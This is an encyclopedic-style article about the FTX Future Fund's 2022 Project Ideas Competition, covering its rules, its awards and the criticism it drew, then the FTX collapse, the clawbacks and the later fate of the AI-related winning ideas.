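# The FTX Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition of 2022

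## The Future Fund and its call for project ideas

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, ran the Project Ideas Competition from 28 February to 7 March 2022. Anyone could submit a short description of a project that would improve humanity's long-term prospects, and the Fund offered $5,000 for each idea it liked enough to add to a public list on its website. It received close to 1,000 submissions and announced the awards on 24 March. The Fund lasted until November, when FTX, the company that financed it, collapsed.

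The contest grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its members give to charities that fight malaria and poverty, campaign for farmed animals, and try to prevent disasters that could end civilization. Their interest in such disasters owes much to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists reason that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small increase in the odds of survival could matter enormously. Members debate these ideas publicly on the Effective Altruism Forum (the Forum), where the Fund announced the contest.

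### The people and the money

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had decided at 20 to "earn to give", meaning to make as much money as he could and donate it. Forbes named him the world's richest 29-year-old in October 2021, according to the trade site CryptoPotato. He was the main donor to the FTX Foundation, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also gave large sums. The Future Fund was the part of the foundation that made grants and investments for the long-term future.

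Four people ran the Future Fund at the start. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had a doctorate in philosophy and had overseen grants on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with close ties to effective altruism. He joined the FTX Foundation in November 2021, according to the EA Forum's biographical entry. Will MacAskill is a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism. Ketan Ramakrishnan is a philosopher and legal scholar. Leopold Aschenbrenner was a young economics researcher. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called him "a driving force" behind the project.

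The four set out their plans on 28 February in *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). They promised to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle reach $1 billion. When a Forum user took the $100 million to be the budget for the first round of applications, Beckstead replied that it was the aim for the whole year. The four wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Their interests included the safe development of AI, the prevention of catastrophic pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers.

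### Why the Fund asked the public

None of these aims was new. Open Philanthropy already funded work on AI and pandemics, and one Forum reader asked what a second funder would add. Beckstead replied that the two funders had very similar worldviews, but that the Future Fund could experiment with ways to find projects. He hoped these experiments would start some projects that would not otherwise have happened.

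The Fund made such experiments its main goal for 2022. It began with decentralized methods, in which outsiders do much of the searching. The team had no specialist staff in any of its areas and did not know how many good ideas it would find if it looked harder. Outsiders might see what it had missed. Beckstead and colleagues also liked that these methods were quick to test and, if they worked, would produce a lot for little staff time. If the methods failed, the team expected to lean towards choosing and launching projects itself.

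The Future Fund's contest announcement (2022) gave two motives, both of which fitted this plan. The Fund meant to publish clear descriptions of projects it would like to pay for and then invite applications, so it wanted great ideas for its list. It was also considering large prizes for finished work later in the year, and it wanted to see whether prizes could get people thinking creatively.

The competition was a cheap way to try out prizes. The Fund's best guess was that it would add five to ten ideas to its list, which at $5,000 each would total $25,000 to $50,000. The higher figure is 0.05% of the $100 million it planned to give away. The greater demand was on the time of its very small team, which would have to read every entry.

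### What the contest paid for, and what it did not

On the same day as the contest, the Fund launched two other programs that also invited ideas from outsiders, though of quite different kinds.

Entrants to the contest could win $5,000 for a good paragraph describing a project, such as a new kind of laboratory, without having to build it or know anyone who would.

The open call funded applicants to carry out projects, either from the Fund's list or of their own devising, and they could ask for any amount. Charities, companies and individual professionals were all eligible, though the Fund wanted shares in return when it backed a company to do something profitable. New organizations also had to send a one-minute video. Applications closed on 21 March. According to its June 2022 update, the Future Fund had received over 1,700 applications and funded 69, for a total of about $26 million or $27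 million (the update contains both figures), an average of close to $400,000 per project.

Through its regranting program, the Future Fund gave outside grantmakers, called regrantors, budgets to spend over about six months. According to the Future Fund's regranting announcement (2022), these budgets typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars, and the first cohort had 21 members. A regrantor found a person or project, judged its quality and recommended a grant. The Fund then checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with its charitable mission before paying the grantee. It also paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their recommendations. By mid-June, more than 100 regrantors had joined, and the program had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million.

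An entrant in the contest needed only an idea, an applicant to the open call needed a plan and the will to carry it out, and a regrantor needed to know the right people. One person could take on more than one of these roles, but the Fund announced the winning ideas three days after the open call had closed, so nobody could see a new idea on the list and apply to run it in that round. In June the Fund had no plans to hold another open call within the next few months.

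Some entrants found the situation awkward at the time. One Forum user had submitted a broad idea that covered a project already under way, and asked when to expect an answer. The user reasoned that if the Fund disliked the idea, it would presumably dislike the project too, and there would be little point in applying for money.

### The list and the form of an entry

The project ideas list was a page on the Fund's website describing things it wanted someone to launch. It contained more than 37 causes at launch, according to CryptoPotato. A small team could take on some of them, such as asking skilled forecasters to predict how a hundred important charts of world statistics would develop. Others were much larger, such as buying coal mines to close them, founding a new university, or holding a mock constitutional convention on how to govern settlements in space. The Fund sorted its work into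 areas of interest, including "Artificial Intelligence", "Epistemic Institutions" (bodies that help a society form accurate beliefs) and "Space Governance".

The list included a proposal for regular surveys of what experts in many fields believe. The Fund later gave $250,000 through its open call to Apollo Academic Surveys, a project of that kind, and said the list had played a major role in shaping the project.

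Each item had a title, one or more areas of interest and a paragraph of text, and the Fund asked entrants to use the same format. Its sample was an item already on the list, "Early detection center", in the area "Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophes". The paragraph begins with the problem that a new pathogen has already spread widely by the time anyone notices it, as happened with Covid-19, and that existing defenses look almost entirely for known pathogens. The proposed project is a system that would collect samples from wastewater or travelers and run a full metagenomic scan, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one pathogen at a time. The scan should detect anything dangerous, including pathogens that are not yet known.

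The sample makes the case for the center but leaves the budget, the location and the choice of who would run it to whoever takes up the idea. Entrants could add an explanation if the case would not be obvious to the Fund, and many did, placing notes and links below the main paragraph. Many also wrote "We'd like to see" in the Fund's voice, as though their text were already on its website. One entrant, who wanted to keep factory farming from spreading beyond Earth, filed the idea under space governance and added a new area of interest, "moral circle expansion".

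### The rules

Entrants had one week to submit ideas, either as comments under the Forum announcement (one idea per comment) or privately through a form. The Fund would credit the author of an accepted idea on its website unless the author preferred to stay anonymous.

The standard prize was $5,000, but the Fund could pay more for an idea it especially liked. It could pay only part of the prize for a refinement of something already on the list, an idea that several people had proposed, or an idea that the Fund would have to work on before it was viable. The rule on ideas proposed by several people mattered because the contest was public, so anyone could read the earlier comments and post a variation. The Fund made all decisions at its sole discretion. It published no scoring criteria, set no number of prizes and gave no date for the results.

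The rules did not commit the Fund to doing anything with a winning idea, such as funding the project or finding a founder for it. The team had a separate plan to recruit founders, which it described as at an early stage. The rules did not offer feedback either, so an entrant who won nothing might never learn whether the idea was bad, badly explained or already familiar. On 8 April, two weeks after the awards, a Forum user was still asking what entrants should expect to hear.

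These terms were reasonable for a $5,000 prize and a paragraph's work, and they made entering very easy. They also left the Fund with the hard part, which was persuading capable people to run the projects.

### The response

Beckstead (2022), in *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, reported close to 1,000 submissions, about twice as many as the Future Fund had expected. The competition's announcement drew more than twice as many comments as any other post in the Forum's history.

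Those roughly 700 comments are a poor guide to the number of entries, because private entries never appeared in the thread and many comments were replies. For example, one entry under the Future Fund announcement proposed small offices for effective altruists in cities such as Boston. Someone replied with a larger version, a standard office in up to 100 towns, which was itself an entry. A third person proposed founding a city. Other readers then argued about whether such a city would need its own restaurants, how a libertarian settlement in the United States had fared, and whether virtual reality headsets would soon make offices pointless. One reader was pleasantly surprised by the number of entries but thought the Forum was a poor tool for handling them and wanted a way to filter them by area.

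The call's reach beyond the movement is less clear. The Fund had publicized the open call on Twitter and given people three weeks to apply, yet most of the applications that interested it came from effective altruists or from people already working in its areas. One commenter on the June update doubted that three weeks was long enough for outsiders to develop a fundable idea. Another, who had links to both effective altruism and the cryptocurrency world, had not heard of the Fund until mid-April. The contest asked for only a paragraph, far less than the open call, but it gave people a third of the time and ran on the movement's own site. In April James Lucassen, a Forum user, suggested that the Fund accept ideas all year round and assess them in batches, so that it would not miss good ideas that came up outside short submission windows.

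## The awards and how the entries were judged

On 24 March the Future Fund announced 22 awards. Six entries won $5,000 each and a place on the project ideas list. Because the response had been so large, the Fund also awarded honorable mentions, which the rules had not mentioned and which came with $1,000 each but no place on the list. It gave a separate $5,000 to Fin Moorhouse, a writer and podcaster, for a list of projects he had published on the Forum.

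| Award | Entrant | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | gavintaylor | A virtual institute to support independent researchers |
| $5,000 | (name redacted) | A translation service for writing on effective altruism |
| $5,000 | Mackenzie Arnold | More flexible rules for approving treatments in a biological catastrophe |
| $5,000 | Marc-Everin Carauleanu | Datasets for AI alignment research |
| $5,000 | Elizabeth Barnes | High-quality human data for AI alignment |
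| $5,000 | Mark Xu | Detailed, realistic stories about the future |
| $5,000 (separate) | Fin Moorhouse | A list of projects for effective altruists |
| $1,000 | agnode | Free expert encyclopedias for every academic subject |
| $1,000 | JacksonWagner | Archives of culture, knowledge and DNA that last for centuries |
| $1,000 | JanBrauner | Research on drugs and devices that improve thinking |
| $1,000 | Jared Mueller | University groups in Africa, Asia and Latin America |
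| $1,000 | Kat Woods | Translation of the best writing on effective altruism |
| $1,000 | Keiran Harris | A site where people in a debate can bet against each other |
| $1,000 | Lennart Stern and John Halstead | A fund that rewards countries for clean energy research |
| $1,000 | MaxG | A portable kit for detecting new pathogens in remote places |
| $1,000 | Nicholas Schiefer | Special economic zones near the US with open immigration |
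| $1,000 | Pablo | Evaluations of past grants |
| $1,000 | RoryFenton | A global campaign against lead exposure |
| $1,000 | Rumtin Sepasspour | Rewards and protection for whistleblowers on existential risks |
| $1,000 | RyanCarey | Offices for effective altruists in up to 100 towns and cities |
| $1,000 | Toby Shevlane | Tools for structured access to AI models |
| $1,000 | Zdgroff | Advocacy for digital minds |

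If paid in full, the seven larger awards total $35,000 and the fifteen smaller ones $15,000, or $50,000 altogether. About 0.6% of the submissions won, and about 2% received an award of any size. The open call required a workable plan but funded 4% of its applications, a higher rate than the contest's for awards of $1,000 or more.

Moorhouse's prize was an exception to the normal rules. He posted *EA projects I'd like to see* (Moorhouse, 2022) on 13 March, six days after the contest's deadline. It proposed, among other things, visualizations of the long-term future, a publishing house for effective altruism, funding for critics of the movement and a research center on space governance. Beckstead thought the ideas suited the movement better than the Fund's website, but the write-up impressed him and he wanted to reward it.

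Some of the awards went to similar ideas. Barnes and Carauleanu both proposed an organization that would supply data to alignment researchers, and Beckstead expected to add only one of their ideas, or a combination of the two, to the list. Two people proposed translating texts on effective altruism, and one received five times as much as the other, a difference the Fund did not explain. The entry with the larger award argued that academic English slows down many readers, that many educated people in important positions read little English, and that translation would bring a wider range of views into the movement. Woods's entry stated the problem and the solution in one sentence each.

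### What the Fund valued

When announcing the awards, Beckstead said that entries were much more useful when they were concrete. A proposal to hire someone to help with a problem, or to do research on it, was far less useful to the Fund than one that identified a particular way to tackle it. Arnold's entry, for example, points out that drug regulators apply the same fixed criteria in a catastrophe as in normal times, so they might block a treatment whose risks are small compared with the threat.

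The Fund also looked for a market failure, a reason ordinary businesses would not provide something valuable, but many entries proposed services for effective altruists that businesses could probably supply best. The Fund also liked projects that did more than promote effective altruism or longtermism. Beckstead wanted the movement to achieve concrete things, which he thought would help the world directly, improve the movement's culture and attract recruits.

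The awards fit these preferences only loosely. The translation service would promote effective altruism, and so would two of the honorable mentions, for translation and university groups. Carey's chain of offices looks much like the kind of service Beckstead thought businesses could provide.

The Fund judged no idea exceptional enough to deserve more than $5,000. The team already knew most of the ideas it liked, and the entries helped mainly by reminding it of a project it had forgotten or by explaining one clearly. Beckstead found this somewhat surprising.

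Rory Fenton's idea for a campaign against lead exposure was familiar, but it was useful because it proposed doing existing work on a far larger scale. One reader of the awards pointed out that a charity called LEEP already worked on lead paint. Fenton, who had no connection to LEEP, replied that he had mentioned it in his entry but had in mind a campaign costing about $100 million a year. Clare Donaldson of LEEP, which then had a staff of three, wrote that the charity would be excited about a campaign of that size.

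The fund had hoped to learn from outsiders, so the lack of new ideas was disappointing. The best ideas in these fields may already have been well known, or the contest may have been a poor way to find new ones. Entrants had a week to respond and a paragraph to describe an idea, which is enough for a known one but may be too little to make a strange one convincing. The results are consistent with either explanation.

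### Awards and readers' votes

Forum readers had voted on the public entries. Two days after the awards, user Greg Colbourn compared their votes with the Fund's choices. Three of the six winners and nine of the fifteen honorable mentions had appeared in the public thread.

| Public entries | Average karma | Lowest karma |
|---|---|---|
| 3 winners | 20 | 18 |
| 9 honorable mentions | 39 | 16 |
| 21 highest-rated entries | 52 | 38 |
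| 50 highest-rated entries | 40 | 28 |
| 100 highest-rated entries | 31 | 18 |

None of the three winners ranked in the top 75 by karma, but eight of the nine honorable mentions did, including four in the top 11. Colbourn concluded that karma and awards were weakly correlated, and suggested that the Fund might have chosen the honorable mentions partly by popular demand.

The figures for the winners are weak evidence because there are only three of them, and by Colbourn's account one appeared in public two weeks after the deadline, so it had been collecting votes for only a few days when he counted. Readers did not dislike these entries. The lowest score was 18 and the average was 20, so none can have scored much above 24. The lowest score in the top 100 was also 18, so all three stood in or near the top 100, which would put them ahead of most entries if the thread contained several hundred.

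The honorable mentions suggest that the Fund and the readers often agreed. But they may not have judged independently, because anyone who opened the thread could see the scores, and popular comments were easier to find.

Colbourn also wondered whether private entries were generally better, since they took half of the top prizes and 40% of the honorable mentions. That depends on how many entries were private. There must have been at least 300 or so, even if every comment in the thread was an entry. If there were between 400 and 500, private entries won at about the same rate as public ones.

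Karma was a flawed measure of quality. One commenter under the Future Fund's announcement noticed that the entry with the most votes, Pablo's proposal to evaluate past grants, was also the oldest. Another suspected that most people did not read to the bottom, and suggested hiding the scores and showing the entries in random order. Colbourn acknowledged that an entry's posting date, and possibly its author's popularity, had affected its score.

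### Criticism of the contest

Several entrants had expected more awards. Colbourn had thought there would be 50 to 100. Peter Slattery, another entrant, thought the thread contained at least 20 good ideas and would have liked the Fund to label more of them as having high potential. He had heard that effective altruism was flooded with money, and he thought this made it more important to draw attention to good ideas. He also warned the Fund not to assume that people, even prizewinners, would develop their own ideas without feedback or a promise of funding.

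Slattery mainly asked for feedback, even if very short. People who had given up work or leisure time to enter and then heard nothing might not enter again. But at five minutes each, comments on 1,000 entries would take more than 80 hours, and the Fund already considered the contest a significant amount of work. The user MaxRa, who had read every public entry, suggested paying outsiders for especially useful comments. That would have spared the team much of the writing, though outsiders could not have explained the Fund's decisions.

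A user named weeatquince, who led a team researching ideas for new charities, asked how carefully the Fund had vetted its list, and whether its ideas were likely to be among the 100 best longtermist projects or only among the best 10,000. The answer would help founders decide how closely to stick to the list. Weeatquince guessed the top 2,500, based on areas they had studied. Voting reform, for instance, was on the list, but voting is only a small part of how governments make policy. Weeatquince also suspected that people had expected more winners because they could not see why the ideas on the list were better than those in the thread.

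Linch, another Forum user, replied that a strict ranking would make a poor list. The best ideas, each judged on its own, might be ten nearly identical proposals on AI alignment, so any sensible list would sacrifice some quality for variety. Linch added that individuals choosing a project should rely on something closer to the strict ranking, adjusted for their own abilities. The reply explains why the list was not a ranking, but not how much vetting the Fund had done.

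Jan Kulveit, who had written about how to establish effective altruism outside the English-speaking world, objected to two of the chosen ideas, translation and shared offices, which he thought could do good or harm depending on who ran them. He argued that a country new to the movement first needs a highly competent local group that can work out what effective altruism means there. His example was Japan, where MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* sold reasonably well in translation but few projects followed.

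Kulveit thought both ideas made the same mistake. Someone notices that successful groups have an office or translated texts and starts a central project to provide these everywhere, although they may be a result of the groups' success rather than its cause. He preferred to fund local groups that already worked well, so they could commission translations or rent offices themselves.

Ryan Carey, who had proposed the offices, answered in May. He agreed that each office needed capable people to set its culture, but said the number of places with such people was growing rapidly. He said central management would save organizers time and let members work from any office. He thought this would succeed where the local culture was decent and people moved between cities.

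Sebastian Schwiecker had set up a shared office for effective altruists in Berlin. It covered only 200 square meters and had not yet filled up, though he said Covid and weak marketing might be to blame. He guessed that fewer than ten cities in the world could support a larger one, and he doubted that a central organization would have saved him much time or money. One office is weak evidence about other cities, but it does count against building 100 of them quickly. Kulveit's proposal would avoid the risk of empty offices by opening one only where a group already wanted it.

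### The Fund's verdict in June

In March Beckstead was happy to have run the contest but undecided about how often to repeat it. In June, however, the Future Fund (2022) reported that the contest and several online forms, through which the public could recommend grants and prizes or express interest, had all "provided less useful information than we hoped". It discontinued the forms for the time being.

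The Fund had by then made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

| Method | Grants and investments | Amount | The Fund's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | The most exciting method so far |
| Open call | 69 | about $26 million or $27 million | Fine, but slow |
| Projects found by staff | 25 | about $73 million | About as good as expected |

The contest had been disappointing, but regranting succeeded. Regrantors mostly found projects the Fund would not otherwise have known about, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The open call took about twice as long as the team had hoped and attracted fewer new founders. It also shared some of the contest's faults. Many applications were vague, and the Fund wished that effective altruists would propose more projects aimed directly at the world's problems and fewer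 aimed at their own movement.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the contest, which was never meant to find grantees and whose awards came to about 0.04% of the $132 million. Its winning ideas also came too late for the open call. Still, the contest used staff time that could have gone into regranting, and it mainly produced a handful of ideas that the team mostly knew already.

The Fund stayed interested in prizes. By June it had drafted several new ones and put $900,000 into prizes for blog posts about effective altruism and longtermism. Open Philanthropy (2022) ran its own ideas contest that summer, with a top prize of $25,000. It asked for essays of up to 5,000 words, which gave entrants room to investigate an idea and judges more evidence of what each author could do. One aim was to find people to work with later.

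### Later lists and prizes for ideas

Moorhouse later published a second list, *Some more projects I'd like to see*, which considered whether such lists are worth writing. His first had gone better than he expected. Several of the projects it proposed now existed, though he put this down mostly to lucky timing, and he had introduced people who contacted him about the same idea. But he worried that people could repeat a casual suggestion until it seemed more authoritative than it was, and that someone would then launch a project nobody had examined properly. He concluded that scattered public lists are probably not worth the effort, and that a list is most useful when its author can also offer money, contacts or advice.

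Interest in public lists of project ideas revived in 2026. In March, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* described eight projects, roughly in order of how much they excited the research group. Forethought's *Our research* page credits the piece to Moorhouse and MacAskill, who had helped run the Future Fund. In June, Austin Chen's *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* (2026) recalled the big lists of the Future Fund era and suggested that it might be time to bring them back, since large sums of money were again on the way. Chen's own ideas included a Nobel-style prize for AI safety and a public evaluator of AI safety charities. He warned that some of his ideas were sound and others harebrained, but didn't say which. Nine days later, in *Surplus* (2026), he invited founders to apply to a three-month program offering seed funding and advice.

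The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, runs the closest successor to the contest. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) began as a collection of invited experts' proposals for projects to prepare the United States for advanced AI. On 23 January 2026 IFP opened it to anyone with a pitch of 200 to 400 words, with no deadline, and it was still taking pitches in September. Like the Future Fund, IFP wants concrete proposals that correct a market failure, but it also accepts proposals that address gaps in government policy.

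IFP's payments differ sharply from the Future Fund's. Someone who submits just an idea can earn $1,000, but only if the idea is new to IFP and leads to a published plan. Most of the Future Fund's favorite entries would have failed the first condition. Authors earn $10,000 for spending 8 to 14 weeks turning a pitch into a full plan of up to 2,000 words, with help from editors and outside experts.

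IFP also provides much of the support that the contest did not. It introduces authors to funders, helps them search for a project leader, and keeps a database of people who want to found or join a project but don't have an idea of their own. Herbie Bradley, one of the original authors, proposed using AI to remove a common type of security flaw from widely used open-source software. He has since received grants from IFP and other funders to explore founding a nonprofit to do this.

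## What happened to the prizes, the list and the ideas after FTX collapsed

FTX failed less than eight months after the awards. In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange could not pay them because much of it had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

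The four people who had launched the Fund, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, signed the resignation letter with Avital Balwit, who had joined them by June. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that the five were "devastated" about the many grants the Fund had promised and would probably not pay. Some grantees had already made large decisions based on such promises. One had quit her job and moved to another country, then had to pay to move home and start again.

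### The prizes and the list

It is unclear whether everyone who won an award in March was paid. Beckstead had said the Fund would contact each winner about payment. It had more than seven months to do so before FTX failed, so most winners were probably in a much better position than people who were promised money in the autumn.

It is also unclear how many of the six winning ideas reached the project ideas list. In March the Future Fund expected to add them soon, often in modified form. The team did edit the list after launch. *All of Nick_Beckstead's Comments + Replies*, a Forum page, includes a comment in which Beckstead thanks a post's author and says the Fund has removed a project in response. An archived copy of the Fund's website from 28 November 2022 still has a "Project Ideas" link in its menu. By then the list had lost most of its value, since its main attraction had been that a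 rich funder wanted to pay for the projects on it.

The Fund could also have helped the winning ideas by financing them. By June 2022 it had made 76 grants and investments in AI, worth about $20 million. None of the examples in its update that month closely matches a winning entry, though the update described only a small share of what the Fund had financed. Two of the examples resemble projects on the original list. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received $1.2 million for work that included an early warning system for pandemics. A regrantor recommended $2 million for the Swift Centre, a new group of forecasters who would predict trends in charts from the website Our World in Data.

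Moorhouse's separate prize is more closely linked to a grant. His list had suggested funding critics of effective altruism, and by June the Fund had put $100,000 into prizes for essays criticizing the movement. Moorhouse helped run that contest. The Fund did not say whether his list had prompted the grant.

In June the Fund also planned to recruit founders for projects it wanted to see, and it had begun recruiting for a start-up of its own. Recruiting might have supplied the people the contest could not, but the Fund lasted only five more months.

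### The AI Worldview Prize

On 23 September 2022, the Fund announced another contest, the AI Worldview Prize, which offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed or informed the Fund's beliefs about AI. The largest prize was 300 times the standard award in the March contest. Beckstead said the Fund wanted a "bold and decisive" test of prizes, and that better answers about AI could keep it from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars.

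The prize concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Fund defined roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Beckstead gave his probabilities for three claims, and entrants could win by publishing an analysis that changed those probabilities enough.

| Claim | Beckstead's estimate | Estimate needed for $500,000 | Estimate needed for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
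| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans will lose control of it and go extinct or lose much of their potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The Fund promised that, even if nobody changed Beckstead's mind, it would pay $50,000 for each of the three most informative analyses and $15,000 for each of at least three others. These prizes came to at least $195,000, almost four times the total for the March contest.

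The Fund also tried to reassure entrants who doubted that it would judge its own beliefs fairly. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, would choose a panel of people with strong records of prediction to review some of the entries. The panel could recommend prizes for work the Fund had passed over.

Forum users still had objections. Guy Raveh thought it was odd to spend so much on changing one person's views, when an argument that persuaded many people would be more robust. Another user wanted the Fund to reward solutions, since the world would need them even if the estimated risk changed a lot. Beckstead replied that the prize was an experiment, and that the Fund had started with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

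David Johnston's more fundamental objection was that the prize would treat two people alike if they gave the same probability for different reasons. One person might put the risk of an AI takeover at 50% because they have no idea either way. Another might do so because they are 50% confident in the specific theory that any sufficiently capable AI is disastrous unless it is extremely well aligned with human aims. Only the second view has clear implications for what a funder should do, such as trying to stop AI development until people know more.

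The Fund did not plan to read every entry and would rely partly on trusted researchers to point out promising work. One user objected that unknown writers would be ignored, and noted that about half the winners of Open Philanthropy's contest that summer had attracted almost no votes or comments on the Forum. The user Linch thought three months was too short for people with jobs to develop a coherent view of AI, and suggested six months or a year.

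The prize had six weeks left when FTX failed. Beckstead, by then writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement saying that payment now seemed very unlikely and that he was very sad about the disruption to contestants. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest with $225,000 for six essays, including top prizes of $50,000.

### Attempts to recover the money

People who had already been paid might have to return the money. FTX had stolen from its customers, and the bankruptcy estate, which collects what remains of a failed company to repay those it owes, could try to recover FTX's donations through what are called clawbacks. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, Elizabeth, a freelance researcher who had received $33,000 through a regrantor, explains that clawbacks are easy for payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy and harder, but still possible,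 for earlier ones. A contest prize paid in the spring of 2022 would have been outside the 90 days.

The FTX estate's lawyers worked down a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, starting with the largest, according to *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024). The bankruptcy court had appointed Cleary to review investigations into FTX. By the time of his report, the lawyers had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, and had concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would probably cost more than it recovered.

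The small sums involved may explain why. By the Future Fund's own figures, it had made 119 grants and investments of less than $50,000 by June 2022. These were 45% of all its grants and investments but came to only about $2 million, or 1.5% of the money. The contest's awards would have added at most $50,000.

Still, Molly, a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team, wrote in *FTX Examiner Report* that she knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters from the estate asking for the money back. She did not know how small a donation had to be for the lawyers not to pursue it. The top contest prize was only $5,000, so the winners were unlikely targets, but they could not have been sure of this at the time.

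Larger recipients had more reason to worry. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it before FTX collapsed. It offered a settlement, but the estate rejected the offer and took the matter to court.

Some recipients chose to return money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, had received $1.25 million. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law said. It called the decision to return the grant particularly straightforward because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters. It thought the question was harder for organizations that had already spent theirs. ARC returned the grant in 2024, minus legal and administrative expenses.

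Individuals faced the same question with less help. Elizabeth had about a fifth of her grant left and emailed the estate for months offering to return it, but got no answer. She planned to donate it to Feeding America, a US hunger charity, because FTX had shown no interest in that cause and the gift would not advance its aims. She argued that people should give up FTX money they had neither spent nor earned, because letting thieves fund their favorite projects with stolen money gives others more reason to steal for a good cause.

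By her standard, the contest's winners could probably keep their prizes, because they had done the work before FTX failed. They had no reason to think the money was stolen, and the Fund had publicly set the price at $5,000, even if that seems high for a paragraph.

The legal risk for most recipients in the United States ended in November 2024. Molly's *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the estate had two years to file claims and apparently did not seek an extension. Recipients should be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement giving it more time. A letter demanding money did not extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand pointed out that other countries may allow more time, six years in his case, but he doubted the estate would hire lawyers there to pursue a small grant.

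Other kinds of disputes continued afterwards. Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed* reports that a judge let the estate keep pursuing $1.76 billion from Binance, a rival exchange. In January 2026 the trust that recovers money for FTX's creditors appealed a ruling in favor of Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026), he wanted $650,000 in bonus pay to go to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. He was claiming money from the estate, so the case has little bearing on people who received grants or prizes in 2022.

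### The AI ideas since 2022

Six of the awarded ideas concerned AI. Efforts similar to each now exist, at least in part, and a few of the entrants have worked on them. It is hard to credit the contest for these efforts, because several began before it and others have more obvious causes.

**Data for alignment research.** Barnes and Carauleanu both wanted an organization to supply data to people working on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Barnes predicted that the market for high-quality data would grow, and it did. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data supplier that was already in business before the contest. Barnes had thought that Scale AI and other suppliers did not fully meet researchers' needs. Such companies mostly serve developers who want more capable models, whereas she and Carauleanu wanted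 to put alignment researchers first. Both moved on to other work in AI safety. Barnes founded METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Carauleanu studied ways to make models less deceptive.

**Stories about the future.** Xu wanted specific, realistic accounts of how the present might lead to a world with advanced AI. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company almost month by month as its systems take over more of its research. Xu was not an author, and Kokotajlo had published a similar story, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, before Xu entered the idea in the contest.

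**Whistleblowers.** Sepasspour proposed legal protection and financial rewards for people who report that their employer or government is greatly increasing existential risk. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to punish people who raise concerns. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which protects certain employees of leading AI developers when they report catastrophic risks. The law does not provide financial rewards, which were a large part of his proposal. Sepasspour later co-founded Global Shield, which campaigns for better policy on all kinds of global catastrophes.

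**Access for outside researchers.** Shevlane proposed open-source tools for structured access, which lets people study a model within limits that prevent misuse and leaks. Outside evaluators now test some leading models, mainly through agreements with particular developers. METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements cover only a few trusted organizations, while Shevlane's tools could have served many more researchers. He had written about structured access before the contest, and in 2023 he led a Google DeepMind paper on testing models for extreme risks.

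**Digital minds.** Zach Freitas-Groff, who entered as Zdgroff, wanted an organization to protect the interests of AI systems that might be sentient, by lobbying companies and changing laws. The field was small in 2022, though the Sentience Institute, an American research group, had already published work on the moral status of AI. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have welfare, now advises developers on the subject. Anthropic began its own research program on model welfare in 2025, and later that year it let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations. Most of this work is research or voluntary company policy, and there is still little of the legal advocacy the entry described. Freitas-Groff has since worked on funding for research into digital sentience at Longview Philanthropy, so he has stayed closer to his original idea than any other entrant.
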